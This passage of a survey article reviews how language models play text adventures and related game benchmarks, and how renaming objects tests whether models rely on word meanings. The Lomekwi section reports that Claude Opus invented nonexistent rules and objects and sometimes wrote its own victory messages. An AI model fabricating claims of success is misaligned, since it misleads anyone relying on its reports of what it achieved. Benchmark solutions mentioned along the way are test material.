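Suppose ℓ for clicking the right product is −0.2 given the real page. If the predicted page lacks that product, ℓ might fall to −2.2, giving a reward of −2. If it lacks only irrelevant products, ℓ might be −0.3, giving a reward of −0.1. Training the predictor with this reward raised the share of GPT-4o's successful WebShop tasks that also succeeded on replay from 76 to 84 per cent. Gains were smaller in TextWorld, where nearly all replays already succeeded.

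A model can also do better than another at tasks in a world while knowing less about it. In *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had agents attempt tasks in TextWorld houses and then answer questions about the rooms, objects and locks. GPT-5.1 completed 69 per cent of the tasks and answered 50 per cent of the questions correctly, while Qwen3-32B completed 34 per cent of the tasks and answered 59 per cent of the questions correctly. Part of Qwen3-32B's lead on the questions may come from the scoring. If an agent had never had a chance to see the evidence, the correct answer was that the question could not be answered, and an agent that explored less would have had more questions of that kind. The questions also tested memory of a house more than knowledge of what commands do.

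In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let agents try any move in an exact copy of a game before making it, which eliminated prediction errors. The games were visual, such as crossing a frozen lake or pushing boxes. Some agents hardly ever used the copy, and most models outside the GPT-5 family did worse on average when it was available. Qian and colleagues traced the problem to deciding when to simulate, interpreting the result and acting on it. An agent in a text game faces the same decisions, so a bad move doesn't show that it failed to understand what the command would do.

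## How well large language models play, and what their scores mean

Since 2025, researchers and hobbyists have published many scores for large language models, ranging from a few per cent of a game to nearly all of it. Much of the spread comes from the conditions of play, such as whether the model had hints and whether it could take back a fatal move. These differences make it harder to judge from the scores whether knowing the words helps an agent act, even though a large language model, unlike DRRN, can explain what a lantern is for before it plays Zork I.

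### Twenty-five games from the 1980s

*TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025), the broadest of these tests, has language models play 25 Infocom games, including *Enchanter*, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* and the three Zork games. On each turn, the model reads the whole session so far, including its own earlier reasoning, then writes a short explanation and a single command. It composes the command itself and has no notepad, map or other tool. A run lasts at most 500 steps. Some games were sold with printed extras that players needed for certain puzzles, so every prompt includes the text of those extras.

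Phan and colleagues also changed the usual test so that the software saves the game after every command and a model can go back to any earlier point by typing, for example, "restore 120". A player stuck in Zork's cellar without the lantern can go back and get it. After 500 steps, the feature made a difference of more than 10 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and 6 per cent for the weaker Grok 3 Mini.

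Phan and colleagues also changed the scoring. Infocom's points often reward exploration more than progress through the story, and *The Witness*, a detective game, has as many as 30 endings, so the researchers instead marked checkpoints on the way to the end of each game. A model's progress is the largest share of checkpoints it had completed at any point in the run, so 8 out of 20 gives 40 per cent even if the player later dies. The overall score is the average over the 25 games. It is not comparable with the normalised scores of agents such as DRRN, which are based on game points.

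Each model played once without hints and once with the full text of InvisiClues, Infocom's official hint booklets, in its prompt. The table gives progress in per cent for seven of the 22 models.

| Model | No hints | With hints | Gain | Games finished with hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8 | 70.0 | 32.2 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.9 | 68.0 | 34.1 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2 | 60.6 | 37.4 | 3 |
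| GPT-4.1 | 22.8 | 37.5 | 14.7 | 0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.9 | 42.1 | 26.2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 15.2 | 23.8 | 8.6 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 12.3 | 13.4 | 1.1 | 0 |

No model finished a single game without hints. Allowing 800 steps instead of 500 helped only a little, and GPT-5 then reached 41.2 per cent without hints and 74.7 per cent with them.

These figures are for models from 2025, and several generations have followed. The Center for AI Safety, where Phan works, has since made text adventures one of five tests in the text index of its AI Dashboard. Google's Gemini 3 Pro led that index in late 2025, according to the center's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. But the index also averages in scores for coding, systems administration and two kinds of reasoning, so a high rank is weak evidence of how far a model gets in *Enchanter*.

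### What the hints add

The hints give a model some of the solutions, so more of its remaining work is turning text into commands. The simplest interpretation is that GPT-5 gained 32 points where it had lacked the right idea, and still missed 30 points where it had the idea but failed to carry it out.

The booklets fit that reading only partly, because they give hints rather than full walkthroughs. For Zork I, the answers about the dam's control panel mention a bolt, then a wrench, then the need to activate the panel. A separate answer points to some buttons in the Maintenance Room. The player still has to find the dam, the wrench and that room, work out which button to press, and come up with a command such as "turn bolt with wrench". A model could understand every hint and still miss many of those 30 points because it got lost.

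The gain of 32 points also combines several effects. Besides giving the player ideas, the hints reveal which places and objects matter, so the player wastes fewer steps on useless ones. They also outline parts of the game that the player has not reached. If a model read a walkthrough in training, the hints might help it recall more of the walkthrough. Showing each hint only when the player reached the puzzle would remove the advance outline. Giving some models the booklet for a different game would control for the length of the prompt.

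Each model had only one run per game and condition, so luck makes the scores somewhat uncertain. Entropic Thoughts' *Evaluating LLMs Playing Text Adventures* reports six runs of Gemini 2.5 Flash on each of seven games, scored by how many early goals the model met. Its scores ranged from 53 to 86 per cent in *9:05* and from 0 to 71 per cent in *So Far*. Averaging over 25 games removes much of this variation, but a difference of two or three points is still too small to be reliable.

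Comparing models is more informative than looking at GPT-5 alone. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored within half a point of each other without hints, but 23 points apart with them. Both had the same booklets, so Gemini made much better use of them. Claude Haiku 3.5 gained only about one point from the hints. It could surely understand a sentence as plain as "You need the wrench", so it more likely struggled to find that sentence in a very long prompt at the right moment and then act on it.

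### Playing with the solution in hand

Affine Layer's *Can language models save us from the drudgery of playing video games?* describes a test that better isolates the ability to turn text into action. Each model played Zork I once, with the manual, a complete guide to beating the game and, if it could process images, a map. A person with the same material scored all 350 points in 360 actions. OpenAI's o3-pro scored 222 in 348 actions. Its successor, gpt-5.4-pro, almost finished the game in April 2026, but an earlier death apparently cost it the points it needed.

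Weaker models made mistakes that a guide should have prevented. o3-mini reached a rainbow and shouted at it to make a pot of gold appear, although according to the guide, the pot was at the other end. Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the guide closely until it had to climb a chimney, which a player can do only with a light load. It could not climb because it had one extra item, a leaflet it had taken from the mailbox at the start of the game, and it never recovered. When the tester added an instruction to drop the leaflet, the model reached 98 points in its best attempt.

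A guide is written for a player who has done everything it recommends and nothing else. A player who departs from it once has to notice that the next instruction no longer works and see why. Someone who expects a heavy load to hinder climbing would drop the leaflet. Gemini's failure is some evidence against its grasp of consequences, which people who favor text games as tests treat as part of knowing what words mean. Older related models could fail the same way through inattention alone, and one run is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

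### Remembering what happened

Other errors have less to do with meaning. In *TextQuests*, a session with its hints could exceed 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The models had all of it in the prompt but often recalled it wrongly. In *Zork I*, they recalled dropping a matchbook in the Studio when they had dropped it in the Atlantis Room. In *Wishbringer*, most could not get back down a cliff they had just climbed, which only required reversing the directions they had typed. As sessions grew longer, the models also became more likely to repeat old commands than to try a new plan.

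*EMemBench* tests memory separately. An agent plays one of 15 Jericho games and then answers questions about its own session. A program writes the questions and marks the answers using the game's records. With the whole session in its prompt, GPT-5.1 correctly answered 77 per cent of the questions about single facts, 35 per cent of those about where things were, and 31 per cent of those about patterns, such as the longest run of one repeated command. It correctly answered 47 per cent of the trick questions about things that had never happened. Its wrong answers to these were the same kind of error as the matchbook in the wrong room.

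One memory program, Mem0, raised the score on trick questions to 92 per cent but lowered the score on single facts to 43 per cent, presumably because the agent answered more often that it could not tell. The questions are harder than playing the game, since they ask for counts and step numbers that a human player would have no reason to remember. But they show that a model can read a game's text fluently and still lose track of what it has done in the game.

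### Zork I, with and without the manual

Gerrits (2026), in *Playing With AI*, tested versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini on Zork I with a short prompt and a long one. The short prompt contained little more than the game's name and the format for replies. The long one, based on the original manual, covered the commands, combat, the danger of the dark, and the aim of putting treasures in the trophy case. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with about 75 of the 350 points, and the models averaged less than 10 per cent. The longer prompt made no visible difference, and neither did settings that let a model reason for longer before each move.

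The number of runs is unclear. Gerrits lists six versions of the models, each with two prompts and five runs per prompt, which makes 60 runs, but reports a total of 40, which would fit four versions. Either way, with five runs per setting, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit, and Gerrits acknowledges that it cannot rule one out.

Another reason the manual might not help when Infocom's hints did is that it explains how to play, and a model trained on text about Zork can already produce commands like "take lamp". The hints contain ideas for particular puzzles, which a model is less likely to come up with. Gerrits also ended a run when the model died, whereas models in *TextQuests* could undo a death. Models that got further met more dangers and were killed more often, so their scores partly reflect how well they survived fights. *Agentic AI gets lost* (2026) describes a small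 informal test without Gerrits's software, in which ChatGPT's agent mode played Zork ten times in a web browser and scored at most 40 points.

Gerrits takes the results as a sign that the models match patterns without genuine understanding, and that they can't monitor their own thinking. The second conclusion has more support, because ChatGPT returned several times to open a mailbox it had already emptied and kept repeating commands that hadn't helped.

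Claude's most instructive mistake again involved the chimney. It was underground with a painting and a bag, and dropped both so that it would be light enough to climb with its lantern and sword. It reached the trophy case with no treasure to put in it, then went back down through the trap door, which crashed shut above it, as it had before. DRRN had also left a painting behind, apparently without having learned that it was worth keeping. Claude called the things it had dropped "my treasures". It knew that it had to bring treasures to the trophy case and that its load was too heavy, but it didn't work out that it should leave the sword instead.

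Gerrits had no human players for comparison. Aiken (2026), in *zork-bench*, gave people new to Zork an hour to play on the same software the models used. They got no further than the models, and a version of Claude Sonnet outperformed them. An hour is short for a game that takes most people days, but their results confirm that players who understand the words can still score low.

### Solutions in the training data

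Walkthroughs and maps of Infocom's games have been online for decades, and models may have been trained on them. Gerrits gives a possible example from Claude Opus 4.5, which wrote, "The maze in Zork I has a specific solution," on entering a maze of identical passages. It then proposed dropping objects to mark its path or trying the exits systematically, and went south. The model seems to have remembered that there was a solution but not what it was, although Gerrits points out that every maze has a solution.

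Gerrits also considers the markers pointless because the model could retrace its steps from the session record, but that seems mistaken. Passages in Zork twist, as Gerrits's long prompt warns, so going south does not always undo going north, and the model can't tell from a list of moves whether an identical-looking room is a new one. Marking rooms was sensible, but Claude chose a bad marker in one run, when it used its lantern and later walked into the dark without it.

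Gerrits infers from the low scores that the models had seen little or nothing of the solution. Aiken's results count against this. One room in Zork is so loud that the player can do almost nothing there until they type "echo". Models sometimes typed it as soon as they entered, without any reasoning that could have led them to it. Yet in 500 turns, most of the models in *zork-bench* collected no more than a couple of treasures and found fewer than half of the rooms.

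*FlashAdventure* (2025), a test on graphical adventure games, directly checks whether models already know the games. The researchers asked two models about particular situations in the games and compared the answers with their play. GPT-4o showed signs of prior knowledge or invented details on three of ten questions. In one case it knew something specific to the game but failed to act on it when playing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed no such signs and played better.

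So contamination can raise a model's score on some puzzles and still leave its total low. Typing "echo" is poor evidence of understanding, because a model that had memorised the answer would type it at least as often as one that had worked it out. But a model that plays poorly may still have read the solution. Affine Layer's tests suggest one reason, which is that even a complete guide in the prompt stops helping a weak player once it strays from the guide. A half-remembered guide would be even harder to use.

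### A game with no walkthrough

The surest way to rule out memorised solutions is to write a new game. In *Text Adventure Benchmarks Revisited*, James describes a ten-room game, built in 2026, in which the player needs three keys to escape. The central room rotates, and its two openings have to line up with doorways in the surrounding rooms. The crank that turns it is two rooms away, beside a diagram that shows which sides are open.

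In June 2026, no model up to Claude Opus 4.8 could reliably work this out, even though James's software kept a map for the models and made them write down hypotheses and predictions before they acted. They tended to think that the crank changed the exits of the room they were in, or that they had to change the diagram itself. Sometimes they got through the rotating room by luck.

About two months later, Claude Opus 5 escaped in 76 turns, against a minimum of 48, as James reports in *claude opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game*. It too guessed wrong at first. It thought the crank turned the entrance hall, but walked there and found nothing changed. Then it guessed that the crank opened a gold lock. On the way back from checking the lock, it noticed that a passage to the north was now open and corrected its notes on what the crank did.

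Two of the keys depend more on knowing what ordinary things do. For one, the player has to put out the torch, because a patch of glowing moss is visible only in the dark, and for the other, the player has to focus light through a magnifying glass. Opus 5 went through three wrong hypotheses and seven failed turns before it solved the magnifying glass puzzle, and at one point it put down the lantern it needed as the light source.

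This is better evidence than any Zork score that a language model can use its knowledge in a world it has not seen, since no solution was online and James checked that none had leaked through the software. But it is a single success in a small game, and James had adjusted the software the night before, so the improvement since June may not be due entirely to the model. *An LLM Beat NetHack* reports that GPT-6 Astra won a much larger game in September 2026. NetHack is a dungeon game with a new layout every time, but the model had access to its source code and so could look up the rules instead of discovering them.

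### Getting better with practice

People seldom finish an Infocom game on the first attempt. They die, learn something and start again, so a model that understood the text but learned nothing from its failures would still play badly. Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks progress in AI, tests whether models can learn from failure with *Earthborne Rangers*, an obscure card-based board game about exploring a wilderness. The models play through a text interface and can read the rulebook and a database of cards, though the game isn't a text game like *Zork*.

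At first the models learned almost nothing from practice. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) covers up to 30 successive games by Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The models could take notes and knew that only the last games counted, but their scores stayed roughly flat, far below the 20 of 21 objectives that an expert reached.

The models' clearest weaknesses were losing too many cards to "fatigue" and trying too few decks. The day ends when the deck runs out, so losing cards faster leaves fewer rounds. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 lost 2.1 cards a round, compared with about 0.6 for the expert and 3.5 for random play, and had about half as many rounds as the expert to reach objectives. Players build a deck before each game, and the best deck may score twice as much as the worst, but the models kept returning to the same few. A written strategy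 guide added between 2 and 3.5 objectives, and the effect grew when Epoch AI later replaced it with more exact instructions. More explicit booklets would presumably also have widened the gap in *TextQuests* between play with and without hints.

The finding from July no longer holds for the newest models. Epoch AI's current benchmark page, *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, reports that GPT-6 Astra scores above the median human player on average and occasionally matches the best. The 13 people in the comparison group each had up to ten games to learn. In its first tests, Astra used one card to avoid much of the fatigue and travel that make the game hard. The best human player also discovered the card's potential, but earlier models, which had the same card, never did. Epoch AI has since banned the card, and Astra's published score comes from play without it.

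A high score could still come from good play in the very first game. To isolate learning, Epoch AI runs each model twice and subtracts:

learning score = best of the last two games out of ten − best of two games with no practice

A model that reached 12 objectives after eight practice games and 9 without practice would have a learning score of 3. In the summer, these scores were zero or negative, within the margin of error. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 5 in one version of the test, and other leading models scored between 2 and 3. Each model began both runs with the same knowledge of English and the same rulebook, so the extra objectives came from what it learned by playing.

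## What happens when language models meet renamed worlds

James's rotating-room game was new, but its torch and magnifying glass behaved much as they do in real life, so Claude Opus 5 could use what it already knew about them. Experimenters can remove that advantage by replacing a world's words while keeping its rules. If a lantern is called a "dax", a model can't know in advance that it gives light and has to learn this from what happens in the game.

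### Three ways to rename a key

Suppose one of ten objects opens a locked door, and an agent can try one object per turn. An agent trained from scratch has no reason to prefer any of them. If it never repeats a failed attempt, it needs 5.5 tries on average, whatever the objects are called. A pretrained model that sees the word "key" needs one try.

An experimenter can remove the model's advantage by giving every object a nonce name, an invented word with no prior meaning. Misleading names turn the advantage into a handicap, for example if the object that works is called "spoon" and a useless one is called "key". The table shows the number of tries in each case.

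| Names | Trained from scratch, first door | Pretrained, first door | Pretrained, later doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary meaning | 5.5 | 1 | 1 |
| No meaning | 5.5 | 5.5 | 1 |
| Misleading meaning | 5.5 | Up to 10 | 1 |

The last column assumes that the same object opens every door, and that the model remembers what worked and trusts it over the name.

The same result can therefore mean different things for the two kinds of agent. DRRN scored about as well when random codes replaced its text, which suggests it had not been using the text's meaning. If a pretrained model's score stays the same with nonce words, it may have learned by acting what the words do, it may have ignored the names all along, or the ordinary names may have contained nothing useful. A model's first attempts are more informative than its average over a long game, because with enough practice all three rows end at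 one try.

A drop in the score can also have several causes. The model may have lost the help of the words' meanings, stopped recognising a game whose solution it had read, or made mistakes copying strings like "5GOSZE6r". Comparing misleading names with nonce words avoids the recognition problem, because neither version is likely to be in the training data. If the model does worse with misleading names, and they are no harder to copy, the words' meanings probably influenced it.

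### Games whose rules ignore the names

In *Hero's Journey*, a set of text games by Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026), a warrior must defeat a guardian but doesn't know which weapon will work. The warrior has accounts of earlier fights, and a hidden rule connects each guardian's class and role to the right weapon. In one game, class determines the weapon's size and role determines its colour. The accounts might cover six of the nine combinations, as follows.

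| | Prophet | Berserker | Chirurgeon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranger | Colossal, crimson | Colossal, grey | ? |
| Merchant | Long, crimson | ? | Long, purple |
| Captain | ? | Standard, grey | Standard, purple |

A player can work out from these accounts that a ranger who is also a chirurgeon (a surgeon) requires a colossal purple weapon. The player must then buy the weapon at the shop, travel to the guardian and fight. The hidden rules about weapons are of four kinds, and four more games use the same kinds of rule for hidden steps, such as whether to drink a potion before or after buying the weapon. The prompt also includes four accounts that follow no rule, so the player has to work out which accounts to rely on.

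Zheng and colleagues scored both success and efficiency. If trying every possibility would take *n* attempts and the player succeeds on attempt *t*, the efficiency is

(n/t − 1) / (n − 1)

With nine possible weapons, efficiency is 1 for success on the first attempt, 0.44 on the second and 0 on the ninth. The main score is the success rate multiplied by the average efficiency of successful games, so a player who wins 80 per cent of games, always on the second attempt, scores 0.35. In a separate test, players had to state the rule in their own words.

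Seven people each tried one version of the games. The table gives average scores for them and for two of the six models.

| Player | Weapon rules | Hidden steps | Stating the rule, all games |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

The models matched people at choosing weapons but were much worse at finding hidden steps and explaining the rules. Seven people are too few for a precise comparison, and some of their inefficiency came from mistyping names and going to the wrong place.

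To test the effect of words, Zheng and colleagues replaced names such as "dragon-blooded" and "obsidian blade" with made-up names such as "krev_A" and "vrel_Z". GPT-5.4-mini's scores changed by less than 0.02 in both groups of games. Qwen3.5-27B scored 0.13 higher with the made-up names in the weapon games and about the same in the others. Neither model's ability to state the rules changed significantly.

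This result mostly shows that these two models could handle unfamiliar labels, not that meaning is useless to them. Zheng and colleagues deliberately gave the rules no connection to the real world, so a large enemy might require a small weapon. Knowing what a ranger is can't help a player guess that rangers require colossal weapons, so even with the ordinary names, a first attempt does no better than chance. Replacing every name in the table above with a nonce word would leave the puzzle unchanged. The commands also stayed in English, so the models could still use the meanings of "buy" and "defeat".

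Some of the success may not have required the rule. When Zheng and colleagues varied the number of accounts, scores in one weapon game rose and then fell, even though the evidence for the rule kept growing. The scores followed the odds of winning by copying a weapon from the accounts. If the accounts mention two different weapons and one of them is right, copying one at random works half the time, whatever the names are.

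A game about potions gave a similar result. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared five language models with 175 people who had played the game in an earlier study. On each turn, the player chose one of six potions and tried a sequence of two or four ingredients. The game then showed whether the recipe was right. After 144 turns, players took a surprise test on all six potions. The researchers mainly wanted to know which potions players would choose to work on.

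GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B tended to find a recipe that worked and keep using it. They did well while they could choose the potion, but their scores fell in the test. Gemini 2.5 Pro learned nearly all the recipes. Molinaro and colleagues then replaced the main elements of the game with invented words such as "daxes" and "blickets", and report that their results held. If Gemini still learned the recipes, as it presumably did, it learned by acting what daxes and blickets do. That would be better evidence of learning than the *Hero's Journey* result, because the potion game had no worked examples to copy.

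But the original names were little help with the recipes, so this experiment also can't show what a model loses when it no longer has useful names. The replacement words were not entirely new either, because Molinaro and colleagues took them from developmental psychology studies of how children learn. The models' training data may have included descriptions of those studies.

In a third version, the potions became acrobatic moves and the ingredients became actions such as "arch" and "tuck". Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had done surprisingly badly with potions, improved substantially because it tested possible solutions better. Its performance during learning did not improve with the invented words. The rules and answer format were the same in all three versions, so ordinary words can apparently change how a model approaches a problem even when they give no clue to the solution.

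### Following chess rules without the word "chess"

In *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026) tested misleading names, though in general game playing rather than text games. In this field, programs receive the rules of an unfamiliar game as logical statements and have to play it. One such statement is that a square becomes blank when a player moves a piece away from it.

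The researchers used 35 games, including versions of chess, checkers, Othello and Pac-Man. In the renaming test, a model read the complete rules and a list of five moves, then had to write out the exact state of the game after the fifth. It did not choose the moves or see any results along the way, so it had no chance to learn a word's meaning by acting. The test therefore measured how well the model could follow written rules.

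They renamed everything except the basic terms of the rule language in three ways.

| Original name | Numbered placeholder | Dictionary words | Random string |
|---|---|---|---|
| cell | term12 | openvessel | AoinIj6 |
| opponent | term14 | calmcompass | Uivv5E |

The next table gives the percentage of answers in which every fact was correct.

| Model | Original names | Random strings | Numbered placeholders | Dictionary words |
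|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.4 | 64.3 | 58.3 | 52.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.1 | 41.1 | 42.7 | 31.3 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 38.9 | 7.9 | 8.3 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.3 | 5.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 9 points lower with random strings, a difference that was not statistically significant but could still be real. A more lenient measure, the Jaccard index, divides the number of correct facts in the answer by the number of facts that appear in either the answer or the true state. If the true state has ten facts and the answer contains nine of them plus one false fact, the index is 9/11, or 0.82. By this measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better with random strings (0.90) than with the original names (0.87). It could evidently work out most of what happens in a game without familiar names.

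Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS did significantly worse with random strings in place of the original names. Some of the drop may come from no longer recognising the games, since the original descriptions came from public websites. Some may come from copying errors, because one wrong character makes a fact wrong. Llama's changes were not significant, but it did so badly with the original names that its scores could not fall much further.

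Both Gemini models and GPT-OSS did significantly worse when the game was renamed with dictionary words than with random strings. Świechowski and colleagues suggest that words confuse the models when their real-world meanings conflict with the rules. Recognition can't explain the gap, because both versions disguised the game, so this is the study's best evidence that the meanings of the names influenced the models.

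The test with dictionary words has two weaknesses. The words were mostly compounds on themes such as nature and furniture, like "openvessel" and "horizoncrystal". If many of them shared parts, the models may have mixed them up because they looked alike. Świechowski and colleagues give similar appearance as a possible reason for the poor results with "term12" and "term14". The words were also more unrelated to the game than misleading about it, since nobody reading "openvessel" would form a definite wrong idea of how a square behaves. Swapping the names of the rook and the bishop would imply specific wrong moves for each piece, and the experimenters could check whether the model's errors matched those moves.

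The effect also varied from game to game. In three versions of Othello, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 70, 65 and 45 per cent of the time with random strings as names, but only 0, 5 and 5 per cent of the time with dictionary words. These three games account for about two-fifths of the model's average accuracy gap between the two kinds of name. In a few games, such as *Battle Brushes*, it did better with dictionary words.

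Familiar names seem to help more as the sequence of moves gets longer. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 9 points higher with the original names than with numbered placeholders after one move, and 18 points higher after ten. A person following a long game would probably also find it easier to remember where the "rook" is than where "term47" is. Knowing a word helps memory, but that benefit doesn't require the model to foresee what a rook does.

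### Nonsense that sounds like a fantasy game

Replacing a word with nonsense doesn't necessarily remove all meaning for a language model. Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu (2026) found this while preparing *Lomekwi*, a game about inventing tools. The player is in a vault with several locked doors. Examining a door produces a random key and a shard of some type. The player can keep examining doors until every key has turned up, or combine the right two types of shard into a machine that produces the key to any door. Actions are limited, so relying on random keys is risky.

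The researchers gave the doors, keys, shards and machine new names in every playthrough to keep a model from guessing the recipe from its knowledge of other games. They compared three kinds of name by having Claude Opus play 40 times with each kind, using the same worlds for all three.

| Kind of name | Examples | Playthroughs solved |
|---|---|---|
| Word-like nonsense | mifkand, skond, varmkey | 24 |
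| Random strings | 5GOSZE6r | 0 |
| Single letters | k, x | 26 |

With word-like names, Claude invented rules and objects that were not in the game. In one playthrough it made up a hint, "THREE AS ONE, fuse the trio into a masterglyph", then a "rune-sphere" that would reset the vault and a "wardbane" to destroy something else it had invented. In some playthroughs it also wrote its own victory messages. It did none of this when the names were single letters, although the prompt still described a sealed vault with locked doors, so the names themselves seem to have caused the inventions. "Mifkand" has no dictionary meaning, but it sounds like something from a fantasy game, and "varmkey" ends in a real word.

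This would not have been visible from the score alone, since the difference between 24 and 26 out of 40 is well within chance. Claude could still open the doors by collecting random keys, even with false beliefs about the rest of the vault, so an unchanged score after a renaming is weak evidence that a model has learned what the new words do. The transcripts are better evidence, although Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues don't report how many contained invented rules.

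Claude scored 0 out of 40 with random strings because it lost track of what it was holding and tried to use objects that didn't exist, which has little to do with meaning. The score doesn't show that Claude needed familiar words to understand the vault, because it managed with "k" and "x". In the general game playing study, however, random strings caused Gemini 2.5 Pro the least trouble of the three renamings. The difference may lie in the task. Gemini had all the rules in front of it and wrote one answer, while Claude had to keep track of its possessions and copy their names correctly turn after turn. The models and the strings also differed.

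The comparison did not include ordinary names, so it doesn't show whether they would have helped or hindered the model. If the names had identified which object was the "machine", the model might have tried to build it sooner.

### Recognising a key by what it does

Ordinary names should be most useful in a world where keys open doors and lava is deadly. In *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors*, Six, Panse and colleagues (2026) used worlds of this kind, mostly small grids in which an agent sees only the squares near it. A language model, Qwen 3.6 Plus, studied recordings of play and wrote a program that predicted what each action would do. A separate planner used the program to choose moves. In the main tests, after ten recordings and three further games, the planner using Qwen's programs completed 83 per cent of attempts in a world with a wall of lava.

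When the researchers replaced the names of worlds and objects with less informative labels, the average reward fell across the grid worlds. One would expect this if familiar words help a model guess how things behave, especially with so few recordings to learn from. A rival method that could also see the hidden state of the world during training lost less reward, and in some worlds it did better with the less informative labels. Six and colleagues suggest that the original names can also mislead, but say that part of the pattern may be chance.

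The new names also did not disguise the worlds. In 48 of 50 runs with these names, the output still mentioned MiniGrid, the public collection that the grid worlds came from. The model could therefore have used what it had read about MiniGrid in both conditions, which makes it hard to say how much the names contributed.

In another test, Six and colleagues examined what the model could infer from sequences of actions and observations alone. Numbers stood for objects, and the model was given no description of the world or its goal. In a world with a locked door, it wrote that "7 represents a key or carriable object" and that one action changed 6 into 4, which it identified as closed and open doors. It worked out the key and the door in most of its three attempts. In a world of stacked blocks that the researchers wrote themselves, it identified the blocks and the actions for picking them up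 and putting them down every time.

The model never identified lava as dangerous. The sequences did not include rewards or show that a game had ended, so they left out the main difference between lava and other obstacles. A model can learn a symbol from its effects, such as what happens when someone carries a key to a door, but only if the sequences record those effects.

The study also tested the effects of names and descriptions separately. In the blocks world, replacing the names of the program's data types with generic ones had no detectable effect on how often Qwen wrote a perfect program. Replacing the description of the world with a neutral sentence cut that rate from 36 to 10 per cent. Each figure comes from only 10 to 50 attempts, but the difference suggests that describing how the world works can matter more than naming its parts.

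### When an expectation is wrong

The effect of an expectation depends on how the agent has to use it. In the lava world, half of Qwen's final programs wrongly treated lava as something that blocks the way. In the real game, the agent can step into lava, but doing so ends the game. The programs with this mistake earned an average reward of 0.46, compared with 0.51 for the exact ones. The mistake lowered the reward only slightly because both rules give the planner a reason to go around the lava.

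The Gemini models made a similar mistake in *Farmers*, one of the general games. Its author had apparently forgotten to state that players keep their other goods when they buy or grow something new, so under the written rules those goods disappear. The models assumed that players would keep them and gave wrong answers. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro directly whether the rules contained mistakes, it identified the omission.

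Someone who knows what "buy" means would probably make the same assumption, since buying bread doesn't make your milk disappear. The wrong answers are therefore some evidence that the models knew what buying normally involves, even though they failed to follow the rules as written. A program that treated "buy" as an empty label would have scored higher here despite understanding less. In a world where things behave as their names suggest, that program would do worse, because it would have to discover every rule for itself instead of relying on what the words mean.

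Neither *Hero's Journey* nor the potion game could measure that benefit, because familiar names gave no useful clue to their hidden rules. The general game playing study had meaningful names but gave the models all the rules, so they had less need to guess. Most of the models were small or dated from 2025, and all came before Claude Opus 5. A more informative experiment would give a current model a text game in which keys open doors, then compare its first attempts when the objects have ordinary names, single letters or swapped names. If the model first tried the object named "key" in the swapped version, then went to the next door and tried the object that had opened the first, it would show that it used the word's usual meaning and could learn a new one.
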